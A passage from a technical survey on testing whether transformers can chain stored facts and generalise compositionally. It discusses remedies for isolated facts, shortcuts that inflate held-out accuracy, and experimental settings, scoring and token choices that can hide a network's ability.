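The first of these results shows that putting a fact in the right position is not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the composed facts provide a link, because they occur both in two-step examples and in the placeholder format, which the isolated facts share. This is plausible, but their evidence is accuracy, not internal states. The layer-by-layer account does not obviously predict the success either. Even with a placeholder in front, *Nora* is still in the input, so the lower layers can find 1962 without using the upper ones. In a run with 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts rose but did not reach 100% in the same number of steps, and copying only some of the isolated facts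 did not help.

The remedies differ in whether they change the coverage of the isolated facts:

| Remedy | What it adds or changes | Does coverage change? | Result when the second step is isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining layers 6 to 8 (Zhang and colleagues) | Isolated facts as pairs of internal states | Yes, inside the network; the text is the same | Substantial improvement |
| Looped layers (Kohli and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues) | Same weights for both steps | No | Success; 84% with both steps isolated in one study |
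| Mixing in the embedding (*DiscoLoop*) | A change to one state at test time | No | 8.3% to nearly 100% |
| Placeholder copies (Venuto and Venuto) | Every fact again, in the second-step position | Yes, in position | Complete with 200 entities, incomplete with 2,000 |

The two remedies that do not change the training data's coverage matter most for interpreting a failed test, because they show that the data can be enough for chaining isolated facts even when a standard transformer fails to do it.

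### New facts in a network that can already chain

All of these remedies apply to facts in the training data from the start. If a network has learned a general rule for chaining facts, it should also be able to apply that rule to facts it learns later. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with looped transformers that had already learned to answer two-step questions about isolated facts through the bridge entity.

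They fine-tuned these networks on 2,000 new facts, each giving a familiar entity a relation it had not had before. They also included 8,000 of the old composed facts, and the two-step questions those facts support, to keep the networks from forgetting. When a question used a new fact in the first step, the networks could answer almost immediately. When it used a new fact in the second step, they failed, even though they had found the correct bridge entity. To succeed, the networks needed either another long period of training or many more examples using the new facts.

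This result is hard to explain by the location of the facts alone, because the layers are shared and both steps can reach a new fact wherever the network stores it. The remaining obstacle may be the mismatch in form that *DiscoLoop* identified. Fine-tuning on a statement teaches the layers to respond to the entity's input embedding, but in the second step they receive an internal state that may be quite different. Mixing the embedding into that state during the second step would test this explanation.

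He and colleagues also question what the long training achieves. They gave some networks extra two-step examples that paired each isolated fact, as both the first and the second step, with a composed one. These networks reached the same internal route, with the bridge entity readable in the middle layers, in 300,000 steps instead of about a million, and were no better or worse at using new facts afterwards. He and colleagues conclude that a network finds the route early, from the composed facts, and that prolonged training gradually brings the isolated facts into it. The shorter training does change coverage, because the extra examples mean the facts are no longer isolated.

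When the extra examples used the isolated facts only in the second step, the networks still reached high accuracy after a delay, but the logit lens did not find the bridge entity in the middle layers. This alone is weak evidence that they were not using the bridge entity, because Ye and colleagues found that a network can use a state that the lens cannot read. But these networks also failed to combine new facts with old ones in either step, while the others could at least do so when the new fact came first. The two kinds of network had similar accuracy on the original isolated facts, so only the fine-tuning test and the internal measurements distinguished them.

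## How a model can pass the test without combining anything

Training rewards correct answers regardless of how the network reaches them. A network can therefore answer held-out questions correctly through a *shortcut*, a method that skips the combination the test is meant to require. Accuracy alone does not show whether the network has used one.

### Different steps, same result

Pruthi and colleagues test networks on new sequences of familiar string functions, but a new sequence may give the same output as one the network has already learned. Take *filter*, which keeps only the vowels, and *mode*, which returns the most frequent letter. For "banana", both orders return "a". For "pepper", applying *filter* and then *mode* returns "e", but applying *mode* first gives "p", which *filter* then deletes. If most test strings are like "banana", a network that has learned one order can pass a test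 of the other by applying the order it learned.

Two sequences $F$ and $F'$ are *composition-equivalent* over a set of inputs if $F(x) = F'(x)$ for every input $x$ in the set. Sequences that are equivalent to one another form a class. To find the classes among 720 orderings of six string functions, Pruthi and colleagues ran every pair of orderings on 1,000 random strings. They linked two orderings if their outputs matched on at least 1% of the strings, and counted each connected group as a class. They then built training and test sets that had no classes in common, and others in which a growing share of the test sequences had a relative in training. These are the results for networks trained to give only the final answer:

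| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 100% | 78% |

Accuracy stays below 100% partly because some equivalences hold only for some strings. Gemma 3, a pretrained Google model with a billion weights, showed the same rise after fine-tuning.

Six random letter substitutions gave a cleaner comparison. Each replaces every letter with a different one according to a fixed table, and applying them in a different order almost always gives a different function. Pruthi and colleagues checked every pair on 1,000 strings and found no duplicates. The networks learned the training sequences and applied them to new strings, but scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. Low variety could explain the failure at length two, where training had only 24 sequences, but it is a less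 likely explanation at length six, where training had 576.

Adding an identity step, which returns its input unchanged, turned this failure into near-perfect accuracy. Researchers sometimes use this step to pad sequences to a common length, and it seems harmless. But with six substitutions and one identity step, each ordering of the substitutions has seven versions, one for each place the identity step can go. A random split that puts 80% of all sequences in training includes five or six of the seven on average, and the networks needed four or five to get the others right. So almost every test sequence computed the same function as several training sequences.

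The control is to assign whole classes to either training or test, but the result depends on how similar two sequences must be to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter cut-offs:

| Outputs must match on at least | Accuracy, no classes shared | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of strings | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
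| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

With a cut-off of 95%, two sequences that agree on 90% of strings fall into different classes, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. The two sets then appear to have nothing in common, but the network can pass the test by reusing what it learned in training.

The lowest cut-off guards best against false passes, but it may make the test harder in another way. In Pruthi and colleagues' examples, the sequences in one class mostly end in the same pair of functions. Holding out a class can therefore also remove an ending from the training data, and this poor coverage may cause part of the drop in accuracy.

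Networks trained to write out intermediate results can still use the shortcut. On the string functions, they sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. This never happened on the substitutions, where no equivalences exist. Scoring the intermediate steps as well as the answer catches such cases.

Pruthi and colleagues found signs of the same effect in Llama 3, a pretrained model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with several solutions to each. They chose nine problems with six solutions each, and included four of the six solutions in the fine-tuning data for either none, five or all nine of these problems. They kept the total amount of data constant.

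Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problem, and only minimally when it did not. Replacing the programs' function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just recognising names. But real programs also differ in length and structure, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

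A table of tasks and entities has a similar problem when two tasks often have the same answer. In the worked example, the last digit of a code equals its remainder after dividing by 5 whenever that digit is below 5, which is true of half the codes. Tovin's code is 23, so both answers are 3. A network trained on the last digits of targets like Tovin could repeat them when asked for the remainder and be right 50% of the time, well above the 20% listed for guessing. The experimenter can count how often each pair of tasks has the same answer, then raise the listed guessing rate where needed or replace one of the tasks.

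### Answers readable from part of the question

A question can have several parts even though only one determines the answer. Kohli and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested looped transformers on long chains of facts. They trained the networks on chains of up to 40 steps, and several did well even on chains of 80. Taken at face value, this result suggested that the networks were resolving several steps in a single layer.

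To check whether the network followed the chain of relations, the researchers took states from one 60-step question and patched them, one at a time, into an unrelated question. Replacing states at the last few relations affected the answer most. The network had learned to predict the answer from the end of the question instead of following the chain.

A small invented example shows how the end of a question can give away the answer. Suppose that four people have these mentors and neighbours:

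| Person | Mentor | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cai | Ben |
| Ben | Cai | Dot |
| Cai | Dot | Ana |
| Dot | Cai | Ana |

Everyone's mentor is either Cai or Dot, and both have Ana as their neighbour. The answer to any question that ends with "mentor's neighbour" is therefore Ana, whoever the question starts with and however many steps come before.

Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making each relation a permutation of the entities, so that, for example, no two entities have the same mentor and everyone is somebody's mentor. Following the same relations from different entities then always leads to different answers, so given only the relations, every entity is equally likely to be the answer. The new dataset had 200 entities and ten relations, and every relation applied to every entity.

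The networks still generalised on this dataset, but much less far. A network that ran its layers eight times during training learned chains of up to 16 steps, and it handled chains of up to 24 steps when the researchers ran its layers more times in the test.

Permutations are possible only when the experimenter invents the facts. A more general check is to delete one part of the question at a time, or replace it with a random alternative, and test the network again. If the network still does better than guessing without the first entity, it does not need that entity for at least some of its answers.

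### Answers that are easy to guess

Even if no part of the question determines the answer, some answers may be much more likely than others. Suppose an experimenter asks 100 two-step questions of the form "In which country was Omar's friend born?", each about a different person, with ten possible countries. Thirty-five of the friends were born in Norway. People often have friends from their own country, and in 60 of the questions the friend was born in the same country as the person named. Training also states where each of these people was born. The network gets 68% right, and the usual correction for guessing gives very different results for different guessing strategies:

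| Guessing strategy | Right by guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten countries | 10% | 64% |
| Always Norway | 35% | 51% |
| The named person's own country | 60% | 20% |

The last row, for the best strategy, is the relevant one. The network may have chained the two facts for only a fifth of the questions. The experimenter can check this by separately scoring the questions where the friend was born neither in Norway nor in the named person's country, since the last two strategies always fail on them.

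*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) deals with both shortcuts in models pretrained on web text. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should recall 1984 and then the United States. But it may also answer "United States" because Johansson and the United States often appear together, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries.

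To remove the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and discarded every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions, which they named SOCRATES. They applied the same check to an older test, Compositional Celebrities, and found that 85% of its questions allowed the shortcut, including every question about the capital of a person's country.

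To catch guessing, the researchers asked each question again with "the person" in place of the name, and once more without the first step. They excluded any question the model answered correctly both in full and in either shortened version. They also excluded questions for which the model didn't know both single facts, and answers in which it wrote out the intermediate step.

The best of the 41 models, which date from 2024, answered about 8% of the remaining questions correctly. The average score was about three times higher on questions of the same types without these precautions. GPT-4o scored 7.6% when it had to answer directly and 92.8% when it could write out the steps, so it evidently could use the facts.

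The best models scored over 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but about 6% when it was a year. Years are the bridge in 96% of the questions, so the overall score of 8% mostly reflects performance on years. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear together more often in training data than facts about years.

Their test may be too strict, because the guessing check removes only questions that the model answered correctly and so can discard genuine successes along with lucky ones. It may also be too lenient, because most companies do not publish their training data and a search of public text may miss some of the documents a model was trained on.

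Yang and colleagues avoided the second problem by using OLMo 7B, an open model whose entire training text they could search. For 110 questions, the model could recall both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. Some models can therefore chain facts without a shortcut, although this one rarely did.

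### A direct link from the first entity to the answer

Training data can also create a shortcut between entities that never occur together. This possibility is central to a dispute about a method for teaching networks to chain facts without any two-step examples. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, suspected that networks fail on two-step questions because nothing in training shows that Nora as an answer and Nora as an input are the same person. Alongside the ordinary facts, they trained networks on what they called identity bridges, examples in which the input and the correct output are both "Nora".

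The networks failed on two-step questions without them, but with them transformers of several designs were almost perfect on the simplest dataset, in which each person has one first relation, such as "friend".

Lin and colleagues themselves describe the solution as a shortcut. They explained it using a one-layer network that gives every possible answer a score for each input token and adds up the scores. The scores below come from a construction in their proof, leaving out terms that vanish as the number of entities grows:

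| Input token | Nora | Other people | 1962 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nora | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| friend | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| birth year | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For "Omar, friend", Nora gets 1.5, the highest total. For "Nora, birth year", 1962 gets 2. For the untrained question "Omar, friend, birth year", 1962 gets 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, while Nora and the other years get 0.5 each. The network answers correctly just by adding up scores.

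It succeeds because Omar's row already favours 1962. In a network like this, gradient training tends to produce tables whose rows are similar to one another. Omar's row has to favour Nora, and the identity examples make Nora's row favour Nora as well as 1962. The simplest table that fits both makes one row a multiple of the other (here Omar's is exactly half of Nora's), so Omar becomes linked to 1962. Without the identity examples, nothing in training makes Nora's row favour Nora, so the two rows need have nothing in common and the link does not form. Lin and colleagues proved that, for a large number of entities and under an assumption about the form of the solution, the one-layer network gets every two-step question right with identity examples and every one wrong without them.

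Leaving out "friend" reveals the shortcut, because 1962 still gets the highest score, 1.5, for "Omar, birth year", which no longer specifies whose birth year to give. The shortcut fails if Omar also has a boss, born in 1950. Omar's row then raises the scores of both years, and the row for "friend" cannot separate them because it is the same for everybody. As Lin and colleagues raised the number of first relations from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily in both the one-layer network and ordinary transformers.

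*Feature Resemblance* (2026) interprets the method more favourably, as supplying the connection that a genuine two-step solution needs. It proves that, in a simplified setting, identity bridges are necessary for two-step reasoning and a network trained with them performs it perfectly. Its explanation is that identity bridges align the bridge entity's representation as the result of the first step with its representation as the input to the second.

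In both accounts, Omar's representation comes to resemble Nora's. In one, the network finds Nora and then looks up the birth year, while in the other it goes straight from Omar to 1962. If Omar has only one first relation, both accounts predict the same answers, so high accuracy on such data cannot show which is right.

Results on more complex data mostly support the shortcut interpretation. Venuto and Venuto trained a transformer on facts and identity examples about 200 entities, with 20 relations that could occur in either step, but no two-step examples. It learned the training data almost perfectly but got none of the two-step questions right. They note that their dataset differs too much from Lin and colleagues' for this to be an exact replication.

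The method may still lead to something closer to chaining under other training conditions. When Lin and colleagues used smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights, accuracy on the more complex data recovered substantially. The internal states for "Omar, friend" also moved closer to those for "Nora", starting before accuracy on the two-step questions rose.

Identity examples can also teach a network to repeat the name in the question. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports experiments on reversed facts, in which a network that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob must name Bob's wife. Within a few training steps, the network answered "Bob" almost every time, and this rate fell to about 10% within 200 steps. With plain identity examples, the rate rose again to about 60%, and the network never learned the reversed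 facts.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained models, which they fine-tuned on single facts. They removed the first relation from two-step questions, leaving prompts about the city where a novel was born. On questions that the models had learned to answer correctly, the probability of the author's birthplace rose even with "author" missing. They take this as evidence of a direct link from the novel to the city. However, a model could infer that the prompt refers to the author, since a novel has no birthplace, and then chain the two facts properly.

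The deletion test is more informative when several first relations would make sense. If Omar has a friend, a boss and a teacher, all born in different years, a question without the relation has no single right answer. A model that links Omar directly to one birth year would also get most of the questions about Omar wrong. The main control is therefore to give each first entity several relations that lead to different answers, and to test all of them. The dataset in which Wang and colleagues found delayed generalisation already does this, because each entity has 20 facts.

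### Entities already seen in the tested role

A test combination can be new even though each of its parts appeared in the same role with other partners during training. A network that handles only such combinations has shown only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense. This is not a shortcut if the experimenter claims only weak systematicity, but experimenters can easily overlook how much the training data contained.

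Vegner and colleagues suspect that a model could pass Hupkes and colleagues' systematicity test without combining anything. Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of string commands from training, but every command still occurred there, and they used the same limits on length and nesting for training and test. Most commands had therefore probably appeared in training in most of the positions they occupied in the test. This is an inference from how the data were generated, but it could be checked by counting in the dataset.

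Many tests with pictures have the same problem. A network may have to recognise a new pairing of a colour and a shape, but the colour always fills the shape, as it did in training. Colouring only the outline would test whether the network can use a familiar colour in a new role.

A network's success on a two-step question can depend on whether training used the facts in the same steps, as Zhang and colleagues found for facts in the second step. Suppose an experimenter adds a new person, Omar, and gives him a friend whose birth year was already used in many two-step training examples. The network may correctly answer new questions about the birth year of Omar's friend, which shows that it can use a new fact in the first step. This result does not show that the network could answer if the friend's birth year were also new.

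Counting solves the problem if the experimenter has the training data. For every test question, the experimenter records how often each part appeared in the role it plays there, as in this invented example for "the birth year of Omar's friend":

| Fact | Stated alone | Used in a first step | Used in a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's friend is Nora | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nora was born in 1962 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
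| Lena's friend is Ida | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Ida was born in 1971 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

If Omar's friend is Nora, the question "When was Omar's friend born?" combines two facts that are both new to their roles: who Omar's friend is and when Nora was born. If the friend were Ida, only the first fact would be new to its role. Accuracy should be reported separately for these cases, because the average could be high even if the network failed every question whose second step uses a fact new to that role.

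The count must include rewordings. If one version of Nora's biography mentions a childhood "at the end of the sixties", it narrows down her decade of birth, even though the question about the decade never occurs in training. This kind of search is manageable with invented data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that nobody can see what training contained for models pretrained on web text, so claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

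## How the test can miss an ability the model has

A network may be able to apply a familiar task to a new entity and still fail the test. This can happen when the training examples vary too little, when the network is large enough to memorise them, or when training ends before delayed generalisation sets in. It can also happen because of how the experimenter trains the network, writes the answers, counts errors or chooses names.

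### Training that stops too soon

Kim and Linzen's transformer averaged 35% on the new combinations in COGS. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) reached 81% with a transformer trained on the same data. They changed only basic settings, many of which earlier experimenters had copied from machine translation.

The largest gain came from dropping early stopping, a rule that ends training when the validation score no longer improves. With Kim and Linzen's settings, the network is checked every 500 steps and training stops after five checks without improvement. When Csordás and colleagues switched off only this rule in the original code, accuracy rose from 35% to 65%.

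Early stopping fails because any reasonable network soon gets nearly 100% of the ordinary validation sentences right. Validation accuracy then has no room to improve, so the rule ends training while accuracy on new combinations may still be rising. In some of the runs, early stopping would have picked a network with less than half the accuracy on new combinations that it eventually reached.

Many transformers add a position embedding to each token's embedding, and the relative size of the two also affects test scores. On COGS, networks scored 62% on new combinations without scaling and 80% when the position embeddings were scaled down. Both versions scored 100% on ordinary validation sentences.

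Changing how the network encodes position and reusing the same layers, as looped transformers do, helped on the string-command task from Hupkes and colleagues:

| Test | Original transformer | Longer training | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, new combinations | 35% | 65% | 81% |
| String commands, systematicity | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| String commands, longer inputs | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| CFQ, high-divergence splits | 19% | – | 20% |

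The 72% score in the second row surprised Hupkes and colleagues. Training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 closed much of the gap they found. In the last row, the same changes barely improved scores on the CFQ splits that Keysers and colleagues designed to be hard, so poor settings do not explain every failure.

These scores are somewhat inflated because Csordás and colleagues had no validation set of new combinations. They compared settings on the test combinations themselves and reported the best scaling method for each task. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing a large number of training steps in advance, or by validating on the anchors' blank cells.

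The validation score should be accuracy rather than loss, the quantity that training minimises. On COGS and CFQ, the loss on new combinations rose during training even as accuracy rose, because the loss on wrong answers grew faster than the loss on right answers fell. Choosing the network with the lowest loss could therefore mean choosing one of the least accurate.

### Notation that carries no meaning

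In COGS, the network must translate "Mia ate a cake" into a logical formula with three parts. The first, `eat.agent(x_1, Mia)`, makes Mia the eater in event x_1. The second, `eat.theme(x_1, x_3)`, makes x_3 the thing eaten, and the third labels x_3 a cake. The numbers are the positions of "ate" and "cake" in the sentence, counting from zero. Any other two numbers would express the same meaning if used consistently, but the network gets no credit for them. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) changed such details of the formulas and trained each version of their networks with 20 seeds.

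Wu and colleagues' simplest change was to delete the "x" and the underscore, leaving only the number. The transformer's accuracy rose from 74% to 92% on sentences where a name seen only as a subject in training became an object, and from 62% to 81% on sentences where the object was a name that had appeared only by itself in training. They explain this by noting that an "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the training answers, whereas Emma, the most common name, follows one 4,279 times. The network therefore tends to predict an "x" where the test requires a name.

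The numbering causes a different problem with deeply nested sentences, on which Kim and Linzen's transformer scored zero. Deeper sentences are longer, so their translations need numbers that never occur in training, and the embeddings for those numbers are still random. Wu and colleagues joined training examples end to end and renumbered them, which put the higher numbers into training without any deeper nesting. Accuracy on nested sentences then rose far above the best published scores of 25% for clauses and 35% for phrases, so the zeros had come largely from length.

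The third case is "The cake on the plate burned", where training has shown phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects. Objects come late in a sentence, so training associates these phrases with high numbers. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data:

| Addition to the training data | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Some objects moved to the front of the sentence | 19% | 8% |
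| The same, with "um" inserted at random | 21% | 9% |
| Phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship", as subjects and objects | 25% | 55% |
| The same, with the notation used for "on the plate" | 83% | 89% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to the numbering. However, only two of the changes, moving the objects and inserting "um", affect the numbering alone. The "painting" phrases also give the network examples of subjects with modifiers, and this kind of wider coverage helped in Moisio and colleagues' experiments. The numbering by itself seems to account for about 20 points in the transformer.

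ReCOGS, the revised dataset, uses random numbers. It accepts any consistent renumbering of the correct answer, with the parts in any order. If the expected answer is "table(1) AND sturdy(1)", then "table(46) AND sturdy(46)" counts as correct, but "table(46) AND sturdy(7)" does not, because it describes two things. The networks no longer score zero on any test, but the subject phrases remain very hard, at 4.5% for the transformer and 13.4% for the LSTM. ReCOGS is also harder than COGS overall. Both networks did significantly better when Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering, so word positions had helped them on some sentences and hurt them on others.

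The control is to train on two or more notations with the same meaning and score answers by meaning. If a failure disappears in one notation, the network was able to combine the parts.

### One wrong token in a long answer

Exact-match accuracy falls as answers get longer. If a network gets each token right with probability $q$, given that the tokens before it are right, the probability of a perfect answer of $n$ tokens is $q^n$. For 20 tokens at 98% each, this is

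$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Suppose a network gets each token right with probability $q$ = 98%, independently of the others, and an answer counts as correct only if every token is right. The network then fails a third of the questions with 20-token answers. If the ordinary questions need 10-token answers and the held-out ones need 30-token answers, it scores 82% and 55%, a gap of 27 points, even though its accuracy per token is the same on both sets. Small improvements in $q$ also produce large changes in the score. Raising $q$ from 98% to 99.5% raises accuracy on 20-token answers from 67% to 90%.

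The formula assumes that every answer is equally difficult. If errors cluster, more answers are entirely correct. At an error rate of 2%, a hundred answers of 20 tokens contain 40 wrong tokens. If the faulty answers have four errors each, only ten of the hundred are wrong. An experimenter should therefore report both exact-match and per-token accuracy, and compare held-out answers with baseline answers of the same length. Per-token accuracy alone overstates performance, because brackets and other predictable symbols are easy to get right.

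A test can also miss an ability if the model ends its answers in the wrong place. In one SCAN test, training answers had up to 26 actions and test answers had more. An earlier experiment cited by Csordás and colleagues found that a transformer got none of the test answers right when it had to decide where to stop, but 76% when the experimenters cut off its output at the correct length. It had learned to stop at the positions where training answers ended. Csordás and colleagues fixed this by encoding the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions, which gave 100% when combined with looped layers. The same network scored only 20% with a limit of 22 actions, which also removes some combinations from training.

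### Facts the network does not have

Wrong answers about Jarn are no evidence about the network's ability to combine facts if it never learned Jarn's code or if training has since overwritten it. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that training a network on new people quickly corrupts the facts it has stored about earlier ones. Karmim and colleagues' networks got 1% of two-step questions about unexposed people right, both after a light fine-tuning that adjusted only a small set of added weights and after a full fine-tuning that adjusted every weight. But the lightly fine-tuned network could still recall 93% of the single facts about these people, while the fully fine-tuned one could recall only 1%. The low two-step score is therefore evidence of a failure to combine facts in the lightly fine-tuned network, but of forgetting in the fully fine-tuned one.

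A test has to measure recall of the specific facts its questions need, because average recall can hide a gap in those facts. When Karmim and colleagues mixed several kinds of two-step text into training, recall of friends' and enemies' names fell to 60%, while recall of birthdays, cities, majors and employers stayed at 88% or more. Every two-step question in their test first requires the model to recall a friend's or enemy's name.

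The usual remedy is to keep only the questions whose facts the network can recall, but a single correct recall may be luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked language models to order historical events. They counted a failure only if the model had given each date consistently across several wordings and then answered each part of the question correctly by itself. The consistency check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the other check. Without it, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, so part of what looked like a failure to combine facts was unreliable recall.

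Yet the filter can bias the result too, because the facts a network recalls may be the ones it also finds easiest to use. Suppose that half of the 80 targets in the worked example have short names and half have long ones:

| Targets | Codes recalled | Tasks right when the code is known |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with short names | 95% | 90% |
| 40 with long names | 45% | 50% |

If the network knew every code, it would get 70% of the tasks right. The filter keeps 38 short names and 18 long ones, and the score on these is 77%. If the network recalls all the anchors' codes, the filter removes no anchors, so it shrinks the gap between anchors and targets by 7 points for no good reason.

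*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for this kind of bias in a different setting, the study of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Applied to recall, the formula is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C)}$$

where $C$ is 1 if the network recalls the fact and 0 if not, and $A$ is 1 if it would use the fact correctly once it had it. In the example, the covariance is 0.05 and the network recalls 70% of the codes, which gives 0.07. The bias is zero if recalling a fact and being able to use it are unrelated.

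The filter also makes it harder to compare models. Of the 30 simplest questions in Yu and colleagues' test, the checks left three models with 17, 25 and 19, of which they failed 0%, 12% and 47%. The models were scored on partly different questions, and with so few questions, the difference between 0% and 12% could be due only to which ones the filter kept.

The best control is to train until recall is nearly complete, so that the filter has little to remove. Otherwise the experimenter can report scores with and without the filter, and calculate them separately for groups such as short and long names before averaging. If the filter's bias favours the network, a failure that remains after filtering is stronger evidence that the network lacks the ability. *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that when its models found the bridge entity,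 the question tended to involve facts that were well represented in training. Yet in one run a model answered only one of 15,815 such questions correctly.

Another control is to put the facts in the input. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large language models answered at least 94% of questions correctly on chains of up to three steps when the prompt contained the facts. Without the facts in the prompt, they answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly, although they had learned every fact. So they could chain facts, but had difficulty when the facts were stored in their weights.

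### Names that are new to the network

Sometimes a model fails a test because of the name used for an entity. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained ten-layer transformers on logic puzzles such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?", in which the network writes out its reasoning before it answers. The input contains everything the network needs, so it has nothing to recall. But the standard transformer failed when the researchers replaced even one symbol with a token that had never occurred in training.

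The cause is how a transformer chooses which token to write. It compares its final internal state with an output vector (a list of numbers) stored for each token in the vocabulary, and favours the tokens whose vectors match best. A token that never occurs in training is never the right answer there, so training teaches the network not to write it. In the logic puzzles, the network left the new symbol out of its reasoning or wrote a familiar one instead.

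The output vectors of untrained tokens also drift together. Lazić and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, each training step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

$$1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, $\eta$ the learning rate, $r$ the largest possible size of the final state, and $p$ the highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example. Once the network fits its training data, $p$ is close to zero and the factor is below 1. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.1$, for example, 50,000 steps would leave less than 1% of the original distance. The network can then hardly tell two new names apart.

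Lazić and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing all the embeddings at their random starting values, which keeps them distinct. Every version of the network then generalised to new symbols, so the networks had been able to learn the logic all along. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if training used enough different symbols or the network had an added mechanism for copying tokens from its input. Freezing is not a general solution, though, because it makes networks considerably worse at modelling ordinary text.

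Experimenters who fine-tune a pretrained model can run into the same problem if they use its spare tokens as names. Gemma 3 has 99 tokens reserved for later use. In the smallest version, these tokens' embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned that version on logic puzzles. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were spare tokens. An experimenter who stopped after 1,000 steps might conclude that the model could not learn the task.

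Rare names may have a milder form of the problem. *TIDE* (2026) describes how rare tokens get so little training that their embeddings end up small and noisy. A network trained only on answers also never has to write a name that appears only in questions. This does no harm in the worked example, where no answer is a name, but it could cause a false failure on a task such as naming someone whose code is 8.

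Most invented names consist of several familiar tokens, which avoids untrained embeddings but introduces other differences. In a small additional experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained networks on symbols up to a certain number of tokens long and tested them on symbols one token longer. Accuracy fell, and the networks often cut the longer symbols short. Networks trained on longer symbols also did worse when two symbols in a puzzle began with the same tokens.

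Splitting a word into more tokens may not always hurt performance. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that language models generally do better when no word in the input is split. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for names in Arabic text, where models did worst on single-token names, especially those that are also ordinary words. Familiarity complicates both comparisons. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that single-token English first names are also more frequent in training text and more common in some demographic groups than in others.

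For the worked example, the experimenter should therefore take all 200 names from one pool, with the same number of tokens each and no shared beginnings, and assign them to rows at random. The main control is to train a second network with the names swapped between anchors and targets, so that "Besk" belongs to a target and "Jarn" to an anchor. If low accuracy moves with the names, the tokens are the cause. If it stays with the rows, the cause is what training included about those entities.

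When the answer is a name, scoring only its first token would favour some candidates over others. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) avoids this by comparing two candidates of two tokens each and summing the log probabilities of each candidate's two tokens.

### More than one sensible answer

A network may also have learned a different rule that fits the training data as well as the intended one. Gandhi and Lake (2019) studied a well-known case in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*. When a child who knows the word "cup" is shown a cup and an unfamiliar object and asked for the "dax", the child usually picks the unfamiliar object. Psychologists call this preference mutual exclusivity, because the child assumes that an object with one name does not have another.

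Gandhi and Lake gave networks 100 words and 100 objects, with one object per word. They trained the networks on 90 of the pairs and then presented the other ten words. No learner could know which of the ten unused objects a new word meant, so the researchers measured the total probability that the network gave to all ten. A learner that assumes one object per word would score 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 100 objects would score 0.1. Almost all of the more than 400 networks they tested started near 0.1 and moved towards zero during training, so they matched new words with familiar objects. Informal experiments with thousands of pairs gave the same result.

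The same mechanism stopped Lazić and colleagues' networks from writing new symbols. During training, any probability the network gives to an unused object lowers the probability of the correct answer, so the network learns to give unused objects none.

Whether this is a failure depends on which rule the experimenter has in mind. The 90 pairs fit the rule that every word has its own object, and Gandhi and Lake argue that an ideal learner should discover it. But the pairs also fit the rule that every word refers to one of the 90 familiar objects, in which case each new word is another name for a familiar object. Real languages often have several names for one object, and a single dog can be a "Dalmatian", a "dog" and a "mammal". Gandhi and Lake found evidence for their preferred rule in translation data. When a sentence contained a word that had not occurred before, its translation was more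 likely than usual to contain a new word too, but this became less common as the number of sentences grew.

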